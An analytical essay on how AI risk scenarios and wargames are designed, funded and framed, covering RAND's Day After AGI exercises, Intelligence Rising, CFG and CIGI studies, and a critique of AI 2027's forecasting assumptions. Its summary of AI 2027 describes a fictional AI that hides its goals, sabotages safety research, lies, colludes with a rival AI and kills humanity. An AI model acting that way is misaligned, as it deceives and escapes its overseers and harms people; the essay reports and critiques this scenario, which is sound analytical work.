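# Whose assumptions get built into AI risk scenarios and strategic wargames

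## What AI scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames are

Governments, research institutes, companies and campaigners prepare for possible future events by writing stories about them or acting them out. Militaries have done this for two centuries. Since about 2017, a small number of researchers have applied the same methods to advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. The results range from long written narratives to role-plays that fill an afternoon. People who commission them use the terms "scenario", "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely, so two events with the same label can yield quite different kinds of evidence.

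A scenario is a written account of one possible course of events. It need not be a forecast, which gives the probability of an event defined precisely enough that someone can later check whether it happened. Adding detail tends to make a scenario more convincing but always makes it less likely. For example, a chain of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, has about a one in nine chance of happening in full. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people play roles and respond to a scenario as it unfolds. In a wargame, which need not be about war, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next, under rules or a judge.

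An invented crisis makes the differences between scenarios, tabletop exercises and wargames easier to see. Engineers at an American AI company find a copy of their newest, unreleased model running on rented servers in another country. Nobody at the company admits to moving it.

A forecaster studying the theft of AI models would ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a leading AI company will publicly confirm a theft before the end of 2028, and answer with a probability, say 15 per cent. A scenario writer would instead choose the culprit (a contractor in debt), the foreign buyer and the week in which the White House finds out, and carry the story through to an ending. Readers can judge whether the story is persuasive, but they cannot change what happens in it.

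In a tabletop exercise, a dozen people would play the company's chief executive, the president's security adviser and other roles. They would hear the news from a facilitator and spend forty minutes arguing over whom to tell. The facilitator would then announce that a newspaper has the story, whether the group chose secrecy or disclosure, because the organisers wrote the announcement a month earlier. A wargame would put the company, the American government and the foreign government in separate rooms. If the Americans tried to knock the foreign team's servers offline, a judge or a rule would determine whether the attack worked. If it did, the foreign team would start its next turn with no working servers and a grievance against the Americans. If it failed, the team would still have a working model and would know that the Americans had tried to attack.

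Practitioners define "wargame" differently. Under the US joint doctrine quoted in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), a wargame needs only a conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) counts discussion-based "seminar games" if players have to live with their decisions, but excludes structured discussions of a scenario in which choices have no consequences. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, use the word for everything from a small seminar to a contest lasting several days, even with only one side. Anyone who receives the results of a "wargame" should therefore check whether the players' earlier decisions affected what happened later in the game.

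### Turns, injects and adjudication

Organisers divide play into turns. In each turn, players receive a briefing, discuss it and make decisions. The clock then jumps forward, by a week in some exercises and by two years in others. The size of the jump limits what players can do, since they can't play out a 48-hour emergency in two-year turns or negotiate a treaty in one-week turns.

An inject is new information or an event that the organisers introduce during play. In HAIWIRE, an AI-incident tabletop exercise from the research group IQT Labs, players draw a random incident and then a series of random injects. Hogan and Brennen had a language model play it. In the incident drawn, a chess-playing robot fractured the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The model's answer, written as the company's management, included a promise to keep all stakeholders informed. The next inject, which was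 drawn at random and so did not depend on that answer, described employees furious that management had not kept them informed.

Adjudication means deciding what results from a player's move. The UK Ministry of Defence classifies it by who or what decides the outcome. Rigid adjudication applies rules and data fixed beforehand, while free adjudication relies on the judges' professional experience. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the judge overrule them, and consensual adjudication uses the collective opinion of players and judges. In the stolen-model game, whether the strike on the servers succeeds could depend on a table of odds, a retired general's judgement or the group's opinion.

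The facilitator runs the session and often also adjudicates. Large military games split the work between a controller, adjudicators and people who help players with the rules, but in a small exercise one person may brief the players, steer the discussion, decide when to end it and rule on what happens. The British handbook warns that adjudicators and controllers can become a "dominant player", which does the most damage when the organisers want to learn about the players' own decisions and beliefs.

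### What a game is for

Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at the American policy research organisation RAND, distinguished four purposes of policy games in a 2020 dissertation, which *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) summarises. Hogan and Brennen explain that these purposes depend on whether the sponsor wants to understand a problem or address it, and whether research on the problem is early or mature.

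| Purpose | What the organisers want to learn | In the stolen-model crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a system | How experts picture a problem and its likely development | What do spies, lawyers and engineers each expect to happen after a theft? |
| Comparing conditions | How different circumstances change decisions | Do players act differently when they know who the thief is? |
| Finding new options | Ideas that break with the status quo | What could a government do that no existing plan contains? |
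| Evaluating actions | How the players' conduct measures up to a standard | Did the players follow the official response plan? |

Comparing conditions requires repeated runs that differ only in the condition of interest. Hogan and Brennen did this with AI players in a game where two fictional countries dispute a province. The instructions tell each leader either to keep the peace at all costs (a dove) or to put the national cause first even if it means war (a hawk). The researchers ran each combination 20 times, with a single move covering one year. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and fourteen with two hawks. The difference between one and fourteen is good evidence that the leaders' assigned goals drive the outcome of this game. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, since a gap at least that wide would appear about a third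 of the time even if the goals had no effect.

None of these numbers gives the chance of a real war, and Hogan and Brennen advise against placing much trust in the raw probabilities. The fourteen runs support a comparison, such as "hawkish goals raise the risk in this game", but the design does not support a forecast, such as "this crisis has a 70 per cent chance of ending in war". Results can be over-read in a similar way whatever the purpose of the game. If an exploratory session turns up a new danger, it shows that informed people can imagine that danger, but not how it ranks against others. An idea from a game meant to find new options is still untested when the game ends. An evaluation measures players against a standard the organisers chose in advance, so a high score cannot confirm that the standard was right. The UK Ministry of Defence states that a wargame can illustrate that something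 is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable, though several games with different players or starting conditions allow firmer conclusions than one.

Teaching is a separate purpose because the organisers already know the lesson, or believe they do, and design the game so that players encounter it. Bartels notes that in short classroom games with fixed rules, students make decisions in a world designed entirely by the teacher. Looser role-plays leave more room for players' own knowledge but also for their errors, and Bartels sees a real chance that playing will entrench incorrect beliefs. If every class that plays a game about AI competition ends in an arms race, the teacher may have designed the rules to produce one. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers in 1966 to pick one main objective, either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give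 them information for making them. The British handbook repeats this advice but adds that a game built for one objective often helps with the other.

### Where the practice came from

The Prussian army took up a map-based wargame in the 1820s, and other armies soon copied it. Written scenarios became a planning tool later. At RAND in the 1950s, Herman Kahn, a physicist by training, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and proceed, to make planners think through something they preferred to leave vague. In the same decade, two RAND divisions built rival versions of a Cold War game, one with set moves and rules and the other allowing players to propose any move. Shell brought scenarios into business. In the early 1970s its planners, including Pierre Wack, gave managers several accounts of the future of oil, including one in which producing countries restricted supply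 and the price rose sharply. When the oil crisis began in October 1973, Shell's managers had already considered that possibility. Advocates of scenarios have retold the story ever since, although one accurate account among several is weak evidence that the method can predict events.

AI strategy role-plays started at Oxford and Cambridge. In 2017 Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play of AI futures. It "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's account of the game that grew out of the visit. Avin and researchers from several universities developed the idea from 2018 on. In early versions, players could attempt anything, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. Later versions specified each actor's powers and resources, which made sessions more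 consistent and less dependent on the facilitator's expertise.

### Three exercises that recur

Much of the debate about such exercises concerns AI 2027, Intelligence Rising and RAND's Day After AGI series. AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes, with dates, how AI takes over AI research, and it has two endings.

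Intelligence Rising, the game that Avin began, is closer to a wargame, although its makers call it a strategic simulation and run it as a training workshop. Four to twelve players act as leaders of states and technology firms for about four hours, and a session often covers ten to fourteen years in two-year turns. CSER wants the game to make radical change through AI feel more plausible to policy staff and students, and to teach lessons from AI governance research. It also wants to use the game to study how these people think.

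The Day After AGI exercises are tabletops based on an older RAND method. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without preparation. They usually play the principals of the US National Security Council, who are the heads of departments and agencies that advise the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has convened them. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. The organisers tell players to assume that technology, world politics and known vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today, and to represent the interests of their office without imitating anyone who has held it.

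In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis. The players ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have drawn up, and agree on what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the group decides again and reviews its first answers. Some groups also consider what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis. Notetakers record the issues that most affected decisions, and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and publish an after-action report, the organisers' account of what happened and what they conclude from it.

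RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat each scenario with different people. Girven, writing for the team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since reported hundreds of runs. Individual reports are based on far fewer. The report on a "Robot Insurgency" is based on four runs, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' (2026) report on an AI-generated virus, in *Infinite Potential*, is based on ten runs with 119 participants.

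### Premises and findings

A premise is something the design fixes in advance and the players cannot change. A finding comes from the players' choices and could have come out differently under the same premises. Suppose four groups play the stolen-model crisis, and the report afterwards states that AI companies cannot protect their models from theft. That is a premise, because the organisers wrote the theft into the opening briefing and no group could prevent it. If the report states that three of the four groups warned allied governments before they told Congress, that is a finding, because each group could have told Congress first.

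The sentence "The government could not trace the copy in time" is a premise if the briefing gave the players no means of tracing it, and a finding if they had the means but spent their hour on something else. If they tried and failed on a dice roll, the sentence only reflects odds that the designer chose. RAND's instruction to assume today's vulnerabilities creates a similar problem, because players who then conclude that present defences fall short are partly repeating their briefing. No game can be played without some premises, and every finding depends on them. The groups that warned their allies first, for example, might have kept quiet if the briefing had made an ally the thief.

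Assumptions enter an exercise at six points:

1. The question. A sponsor who asks how Washington should respond to the theft has already decided that the response is Washington's to make.
2. The storyline, in which a writer decides who took the model, what it can do and how fast events move.
3. The roles. If nobody plays the foreign government, its behaviour comes from the script or from the facilitator.
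4. The people who fill the roles. Twelve retired diplomats and twelve security engineers would take the same briefing in different directions.
5. The rules, including the length of a turn, the odds of success and the freedom of the judge.
6. The report, for which somebody picks a handful of results out of hours of talk.

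## Who pays, who writes and what counts as the problem

Three organisers could build very different exercises around the stolen AI model. The first asks how the American government should respond. The players are security officials, and their moves are things officials do, such as tracing the copy, attacking the servers or warning allies. A player can complain that nobody should have built the model, but has no way to act on the complaint. The second organiser asks who should decide whether a company may build a model this dangerous. That exercise needs legislators, shareholders and perhaps members of the public, and it could end with the players taking the decision away from the company. The third starts with a hospital that has to shut down its scheduling software because it runs on the same model. Nurses and patients play themselves, and the foreign buyer may never come up.

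RAND's Day After AGI exercises focus on how the United States should respond to a crisis, because Smith and colleagues expect the government to develop AGI policy through crises rather than mainly in advance. Players in the Robot Insurgency runs called for faster analysis of AI systems, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan. These items are findings, since other players might have named different ones. But the RAND team chose to record the capabilities and plans that players found missing, which ensured that the output would be a list of things for the government to acquire.

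Scenario writers also narrow the problem when they choose what may vary. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, began *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025) with 25 factors and kept nine, including automated AI research, a narrow American lead over China and a binding international safety agreement. Each of the nine either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations that the team then thinned out and grouped. CFG dropped job loss, defined as AI pushing American unemployment up by at least five percentage points, because it considered this largely a result of how autonomous AI systems become. It also dropped public backlash, on the grounds that this mainly matters by making a halt or a treaty more likely.

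CFG wanted factors that were as independent of each other as possible, and by that standard leaving out unemployment is reasonable. But labour law and taxation could change how many people lose their jobs even if the technology stayed the same, and no two of the 512 combinations differ only in that respect. The written scenarios do describe economic effects and public reactions, but a trade union commissioning the same study would probably still have made unemployment one of the nine factors. CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are freely downloadable but not misused on a large scale. It thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, though it did not consider these futures unlikely.

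Participants in a national security exercise can consider who should hold power. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, hosted by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. In one of the five scenarios, a single actor controls an artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The recommendations include safeguards against control by a chief executive and allies, a political leader or one country. The roughly 30 attendees included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, so some of those discussing concentrated power worked for institutions that might come to hold it. The report recommends consulting citizens about acceptable risk, but this would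 happen after the workshop.

The report's "overarching finding" is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Much of this was assumed at the outset. Before they met, participants received a paper in which Cass-Beggs and da Mota described five scenarios, three of them with superintelligence by 2030. Participants could still have called such preparation a waste of money, so their agreement would be some evidence for the finding. But readers can't tell how many agreed, because the participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, and the report does not necessarily reflect all their views.

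### The money and the authors

Philanthropists concerned about catastrophic risks from AI pay for much of this work. The RAND centre that runs the Day After AGI exercises uses operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues name eight sources of gifts or grant recommendations: Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Some of these sources are connected. Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, on its grants.

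RAND states that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations" and that the centre initiated the research independently. Even if both statements are true, donors still choose which centres to support. This one exists to help decision-makers prepare for the security and geopolitical consequences of AGI, so a donor can bring more attention to that subject by funding the centre, without interfering with an analyst's conclusions.

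The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, is a smaller organisation with fewer sources of money. It discloses that it depends primarily on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $2,035,000 for the project's general support, including a $500,000 pledge to match other donations. This was the largest entry in a $34.33 million round. The round's money comes from Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who is also on RAND's list.

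Twelve evaluators estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator, software combined the numbers, and he could then adjust the results. Three of the evaluators formed a "Fairness Track" and recommended nothing for the AI Futures Project or for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (a separate unit from the AGI centre). Other evaluators recommended $1,022,000 for the Technology and Security Policy Center. The Fairness evaluators may not have disapproved of these applicants, since they directed only $1.8 million in all and may have expected colleagues to cover them. Still, if Tallinn had deferred mainly to those three, his money would probably have funded different work.

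The funding for Intelligence Rising is harder to trace. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game, and according to CSER a charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022. The designers wanted to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks, so they already assumed that those risks deserved more attention. Modeling Cooperation builds the workshop software and describes it as its main project on a Manifund crowdfunding page, *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $66,000 for Modeling Cooperation in 2025, again with nothing from the Fairness Track. Tallinn has therefore supported an organisation behind each of the three best-known exercises, although the grant connected with Intelligence Rising was small and went to the software makers.

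The authors also draw on each other's expertise and work. CFG consulted 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and a colleague from the AI Futures Project, a RAND researcher, and both Cass-Beggs and da Mota. It deliberately left out people with direct industry affiliations, to stay independent of commercial interests. When CFG projected how much computing power future AI systems would need, it usually took its upper limit from AI 2027. The Canadian report lists AI 2027 and the CFG scenarios among its examples of scenario studies. The declared purpose of CIGI's programme is to advance the international governance needed to manage global AI risks, so its report was always likely to recommend more international cooperation.

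### When the public is the threat

AI companies run exercises too, and outsiders learn much less about them. On 9 October 2026 the technology site Futurism published *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026), which described "Pentagon-style" war games at leading AI companies and credited the news to Axios. The Axios article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), had appeared that morning. It concerns executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, whereas the Futurism headline names only OpenAI, and it mentions the Pentagon's war games only as a comparison.

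OpenAI confirmed less than either headline suggests. A spokesperson told Curi that teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and that the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The claim that the planning covers a public revolt comes from Curi, who does not attribute it to any named person. Neither article describes opposing players, rules or a judge, and the spokesperson's description sounds more like a tabletop exercise than a wargame.

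If Curi's account is right, the question the planners chose matters more than the exercise's label. By that account, the executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians pass afterwards. A month before the midterm elections, the planners assumed that Democrats would gain power and move fast to shut down AI. They took the catastrophe as given and treated the public's anger as the problem to solve, whereas people who had lost their water supply might want to start by asking who was liable. The companies can reasonably argue that legislators who understand AI will write better laws in an emergency, and preparing for the political aftermath doesn't stop a company from working on prevention elsewhere.

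### Power in scenario planning

Scenario-planning researchers had criticised the exclusion of affected people well before AI exercises became common. In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright object that scenario projects typically serve senior decision-makers, while the people who will live with the results are left out. An earlier method of theirs was meant to correct this by having teams ask of every scenario "Who gains and who loses; by which mechanisms of power?" They concede that it usually treated the excluded as subjects of research. A team could finish its work without those people knowing they had been considered.

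Inviting them may not be enough either. Cairns and Wright draw on Bent Flyvbjerg's long study of a town planning project in Denmark, which involved businesses, trade unions, police and citizens' groups. Flyvbjerg found that participants presented arguments as rational analysis when they were really justifying, after the fact, what power had already decided. Cairns and Wright conclude that a powerful body may praise a local plan in public and quietly work against it. Their augmented method, which they call Power-Rationality Scenario Analysis, therefore makes likely resistance part of the exercise. It has eight stages, and a team can return to any of them:

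1. Agree on the issue in a few clear words. Their example is sustainable public transport for all citizens, with zero emissions by 2030.
2. Choose a scenario method that suits the purpose and the time participants can spare.
3. Identify everyone who can affect the issue or will feel its effects, now or later, and map how much power and how much interest each group has.
4. Write the scenarios with the affected people, and test them through role-play and deliberate challenge.
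5. Develop strategies that would meet those people's needs across the whole set of scenarios.
6. For each pairing of strategy and scenario, work out what would happen to every group and how it would respond, including groups with power that have so far taken no interest.
7. Turn the strategies into plans that specify who does what and with which resources, and how to engage powerful groups whose interests conflict with them.
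8. Keep checking progress after the project ends, and revise the plans when something blocks them.

In the stolen model scenario, stage three would bring in the hospital's patients, who have a great deal at stake and almost no power. In stage six, participants would consider what the AI company would do if the patients' preferred answer were a legal right to switch to another supplier. When people can't attend, someone else should play their role, as Cairns and Wright recommend based on experiments by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong. Students who only thought about the parties' roles in past conflicts predicted the outcomes no better than chance, but students who acted out the roles together did far better. The conflicts included a pay dispute with nurses, where ordinary experience is a decent guide, but experience may help less with unprecedented events.

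Cairns and Wright make a stronger case that the problem exists than that their method would solve it. They offer a conceptual model but report no trial of it, and they cite a review of 23 participatory scenario projects that found effects lasting more than a year in only two. Their method requires stable power relations and mutual respect, which they admit may be nearly impossible to establish. These conditions are rarest in the disputes where excluded people most need help. The method also aims to benefit the "directly affected" community, which can be identified for a bus network but might include most of humanity for advanced AI. Whoever selects that community's representatives regains much of the power the method was meant to share.

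Inviting a wider range of participants also doesn't remove the assumptions they all share. Scholars of science and technology use the word "imaginaries" for visions of the future that a society shares and its institutions sustain. They argue that these visions shape scenarios largely unnoticed, and that organisers should examine them openly. The Ottawa scenarios combine three variables: how quickly AI gains abilities, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Participants could disagree about all three and still assume that a few leading developers will advance AI towards superintelligence. The scenarios don't vary what people use AI for or who owns it. The shared vision may be right, but participants will seldom challenge it unless the organisers ask them to.

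Critics of participatory planning add that the results tend to reflect the interests of whoever starts the process, since that person usually sets the question, the participants and the timetable. The Mont Fleur scenarios, which brought rival groups together near the end of white rule in South Africa, show how hard this is to judge. In one scenario, "Icarus", heavy social spending after the transition led to a balance of payments crisis and a falling currency. Cairns and Wright credit it with persuading all the groups to avoid that path. The scenario suited owners of wealth, who had reason to fear such spending. It may also have been sound economics, in which case poorer South Africans benefited too. Cairns and Wright doubt that the project did much for the population in the long run, citing the country's later position in rankings of corruption and happiness. But too much else happened in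 those years to infer the effect of one set of scenarios from rankings.

### The same charge against existential-risk research

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes where Intelligence Rising began, made a related criticism of research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the field depends on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will transform human life, the view that more happy lives make a better world, and the belief that the very long-term future matters most. Few people hold all three. Treating lost "potential" as a catastrophe also requires someone to decide what humanity's potential is, and Cremer and Kemp object to a small, unrepresentative group deciding this for everyone. They want more varied researchers,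 more democratic judgement about acceptable risks, and a clearer separation between studying how extinction might happen and arguing about how bad it would be.

Cremer and Kemp also wrote that colleagues had disagreed with them over whether publishing might cost them and their institutions funding. Their account describes fear of donors but doesn't prove that any donor would have retaliated. It suggests how money can limit criticism even when funders give no instructions.

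In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community held together by online forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Each activity supplies the others with recruits and credibility, and members carry the community's views into companies, universities and policy organisations. The AI Futures Project's staff fit this description. Two of its researchers were fellows of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $572,000 in 2025. Another helped to found the forecasting group Sage, for which the fund recommended $170,000. But climate scientists and epidemiologists also train one another and share funders. The pattern becomes a problem when outsiders can't get their views considered or when nothing could show the community that it was wrong.

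### How much weight shared funding can bear

None of this shows that a conclusion in AI 2027 or a RAND report is false, because who paid for a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. There is also little evidence that funders buy conclusions. Kokotajlo published a detailed AI scenario in 2021, four years before the $2 million recommendation. A simpler explanation is that donors find people who already share their concerns and fund more of their work. The AI 2027 team's fundraising page, Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, proposed a new ending with slower progress to make clear that the team was not confident of AGI by 2027 or soon after.

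Readers can infer less from agreement between exercises when those exercises share origins. Suppose a reader gives even odds to the claim that automated AI research will soon transform the world, and that an exercise is twice as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. Three independent exercises that all support the claim should raise the odds to eight to one. If two of them took the assumption from the third, the odds should rise only to two to one. The real exercises fall in between, because CFG and CIGI did their own work and both included futures in which progress stalls or levels off.

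The organisers' safeguards are better at catching mistakes in a scenario than at testing whether it asks the right questions. The two colleagues who reviewed the Robot Insurgency report for Smith and colleagues could catch an error or an overstatement, but they had less reason to ask whether a national security meeting was the right way to frame AI risk. Outside criticism changed more at CFG, where experts persuaded the team that an arms race might settle into a long stand-off, and the team wrote a second ending. Disclosure lets readers trace connections like the ones above, although they cannot do so for the AI Futures Project's unnamed donor. A list of donors also does not show which questions an organisation considered and dropped. CFG's published list of rejected factors is more useful for that, and it allows readers to criticise the omission of job loss.

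The organisers can also reply that someone had to start the work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their scenarios partly to bring out "largely neglected risks", and Modeling Cooperation says on its crowdfunding page that no one else is building software to let decision-makers experience AI competition. The few researchers on a neglected subject will naturally know each other and apply to the same few funders. This fairly explains how the overlap arose, but it becomes a weaker excuse as the field grows. EA Funds, a philanthropic fund manager, is launching a Transformative AI Fund because it expects a lot of new money to arrive soon and thinks there are too few organisations to use it. Some of that money could pay for a trade union or a patients' association to commission an exercise from the same designers, using the same technology forecast but asking its own question.

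## Writing the storyline: pace, branches and endings

Once a sponsor has settled on a question, someone writes the story and sets its pace. If the stolen model takes a year to become dangerous, governments have time to negotiate, but if it takes a week, they can do little except attack the servers. Readers rarely notice that the writer chose this pace, because they see it as part of the plot.

AI 2027 makes such choices easier to study than most scenarios do. Its authors published their reasoning, critics went through the story month by month, and the authors have since changed parts of it.

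### How the authors worked

The AI Futures Project's website for *AI 2027* lists five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record, and Thomas Larsen founded a group that advises American politicians on AI. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security for the scenario. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered part-time, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and rewrote the text to make it engaging.

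The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, repeating this several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI research. These figures don't indicate how many of the advisers found the story believable.

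Lifland described how the team used the site's numerical forecasts in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. The team finished the computing forecast early and used it in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. By then, moving the plot by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so the team changed little. The story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's own median estimate when drafting began in early 2024. The later forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones, but they mainly explain a date the team had already chosen.

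### What happens in the story

The fictional American company OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026 its models speed up its algorithmic progress by 50 per cent. In February 2027 China steals the weights of the Agent-2 model (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run it). In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human and raises the speed of progress to four times normal. Progress reaches ten times normal speed in June and about 50 times in September, when Agent-4 arrives and a year of progress takes a week.

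Agent-4 has goals of its own and quietly sabotages research that could expose them. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice warning signs but can't prove anything. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the reader clicks on one of two endings.

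In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and officials come to depend on that successor's advice. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a treaty that looks like a peace deal but serves only the two of them. By the end of 2028 factories are producing a million robots a month. In mid-2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons.

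In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, the 6–4 vote goes the other way, which requires only two people to change their minds. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, thinks in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president has most of five rival companies' computing power sold to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. A committee of executives and officials ends up controlling the superintelligence and mostly behaves well.

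### The arithmetic of detail

A story with eight steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 17 per cent chance of coming true in full.

The story may still be more likely than any other. If a version departs from it at one step, taking an alternative with a 20 per cent chance, and every other step is 80 per cent likely, that version has a probability of only about 4 per cent. But the departure could come at any of the eight steps, and the eight versions together have a probability of 34 per cent, twice that of the original. A reader should therefore expect a world that resembles the story in most respects but differs from it somewhere.

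Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't guarantee the most likely story. If a first step with a 20 per cent chance made everything after it certain, that path would be more likely than the 17 per cent one. A team that keeps asking "what would happen next?" could miss it.

The low figure is a good reason not to build a policy that works only if all eight steps occur, but not to dismiss the ending, which other paths may also reach. Lifland told AXRP that he considers human extinction "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs run everything, and that the bioweapon is just one way it could happen. If he is right, doubts about the bioweapon hardly matter. But describing one path in detail doesn't show that many paths lead to extinction, so that claim needs its own argument. Lifland also recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the specific goals that the AIs develop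 in the story. By that estimate, the full story is at most 20 per cent likely, even before its other details are considered.

Choosing the most likely event at each step also makes a scenario improbably calm. Lifland gave the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63 per cent. He thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, although critics would have attacked each one as far-fetched.

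Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the story "unrealistically smooth" for the same reason. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which MIRI published but which gives his own views, he compares the story to a building plan that leaves out everything that could go wrong. Wars, tariffs and scandals can delay AI by more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up, so the most likely year for a milestone (the mode) can come well before the year by which it has a 50% chance of having happened (the median). Harms put the mode at the end of 2027 and the median around 2030 or 2031.

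The AI 2027 team held a similar view, but the title made it hard to see because a year in a title looks like a prediction. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI was about 2031 when AI 2027 came out. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was the team's most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. This information had been in a footnote from the start.

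### How fast research speeds up

Most of the plot depends on AI taking over AI research within about two years. The estimate of when this happens is based on the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. The estimate gives substantial weight to the possibility that the doubling time would keep getting shorter.

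Small differences in that assumption have large effects. The table starts with an AI that can do one-hour tasks in March 2025, roughly METR's estimate for the best model at the time, and shows when the horizon would reach 80,000 hours, about the length of a career. This is a simplification, since the original model accounts for computing power and better algorithms, not just the passage of time.

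| Assumption about the doublings | Career-length tasks |
|---|---|
| Every seven months | September 2034 |
| Every four months | August 2030 |
| Four months at first, each 1 per cent shorter than the last | March 2030 |
| Four months at first, each 10 per cent shorter than the last | December 2027 |

With the 10 per cent assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time. The starting point then makes little difference. If the AIs of March 2025 could manage only one-second tasks, the date in the last row would be about five months later. With steady four-month doublings, it would be almost four years later.

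The pseudonymous physicist titotal made this objection in a long critique in June 2025, arguing that the shape of the curve had little empirical support and largely determined the result. Lifland's main defence of the shape is that AI should eventually beat the best human at tasks of any length, which implies an infinite horizon. He also thinks an AI that can handle a hundred-year task needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, while going from one minute to five requires many. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither determines when the curve should shoot up. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, asked why this should happen in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had chosen the rate largely from his own sense of how hard each jump would be, with some weight on past data.

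In July 2025 the AI Futures Project announced updates that moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In December it corrected a graph in the scenario because the original curve had not come from its model. But the team kept the disputed assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland gave this a weight of 45 per cent in the first model and gives it about 90 per cent in the newer one. Readers who heard only that the timeline had slipped would not know that he had become more confident in the assumption.

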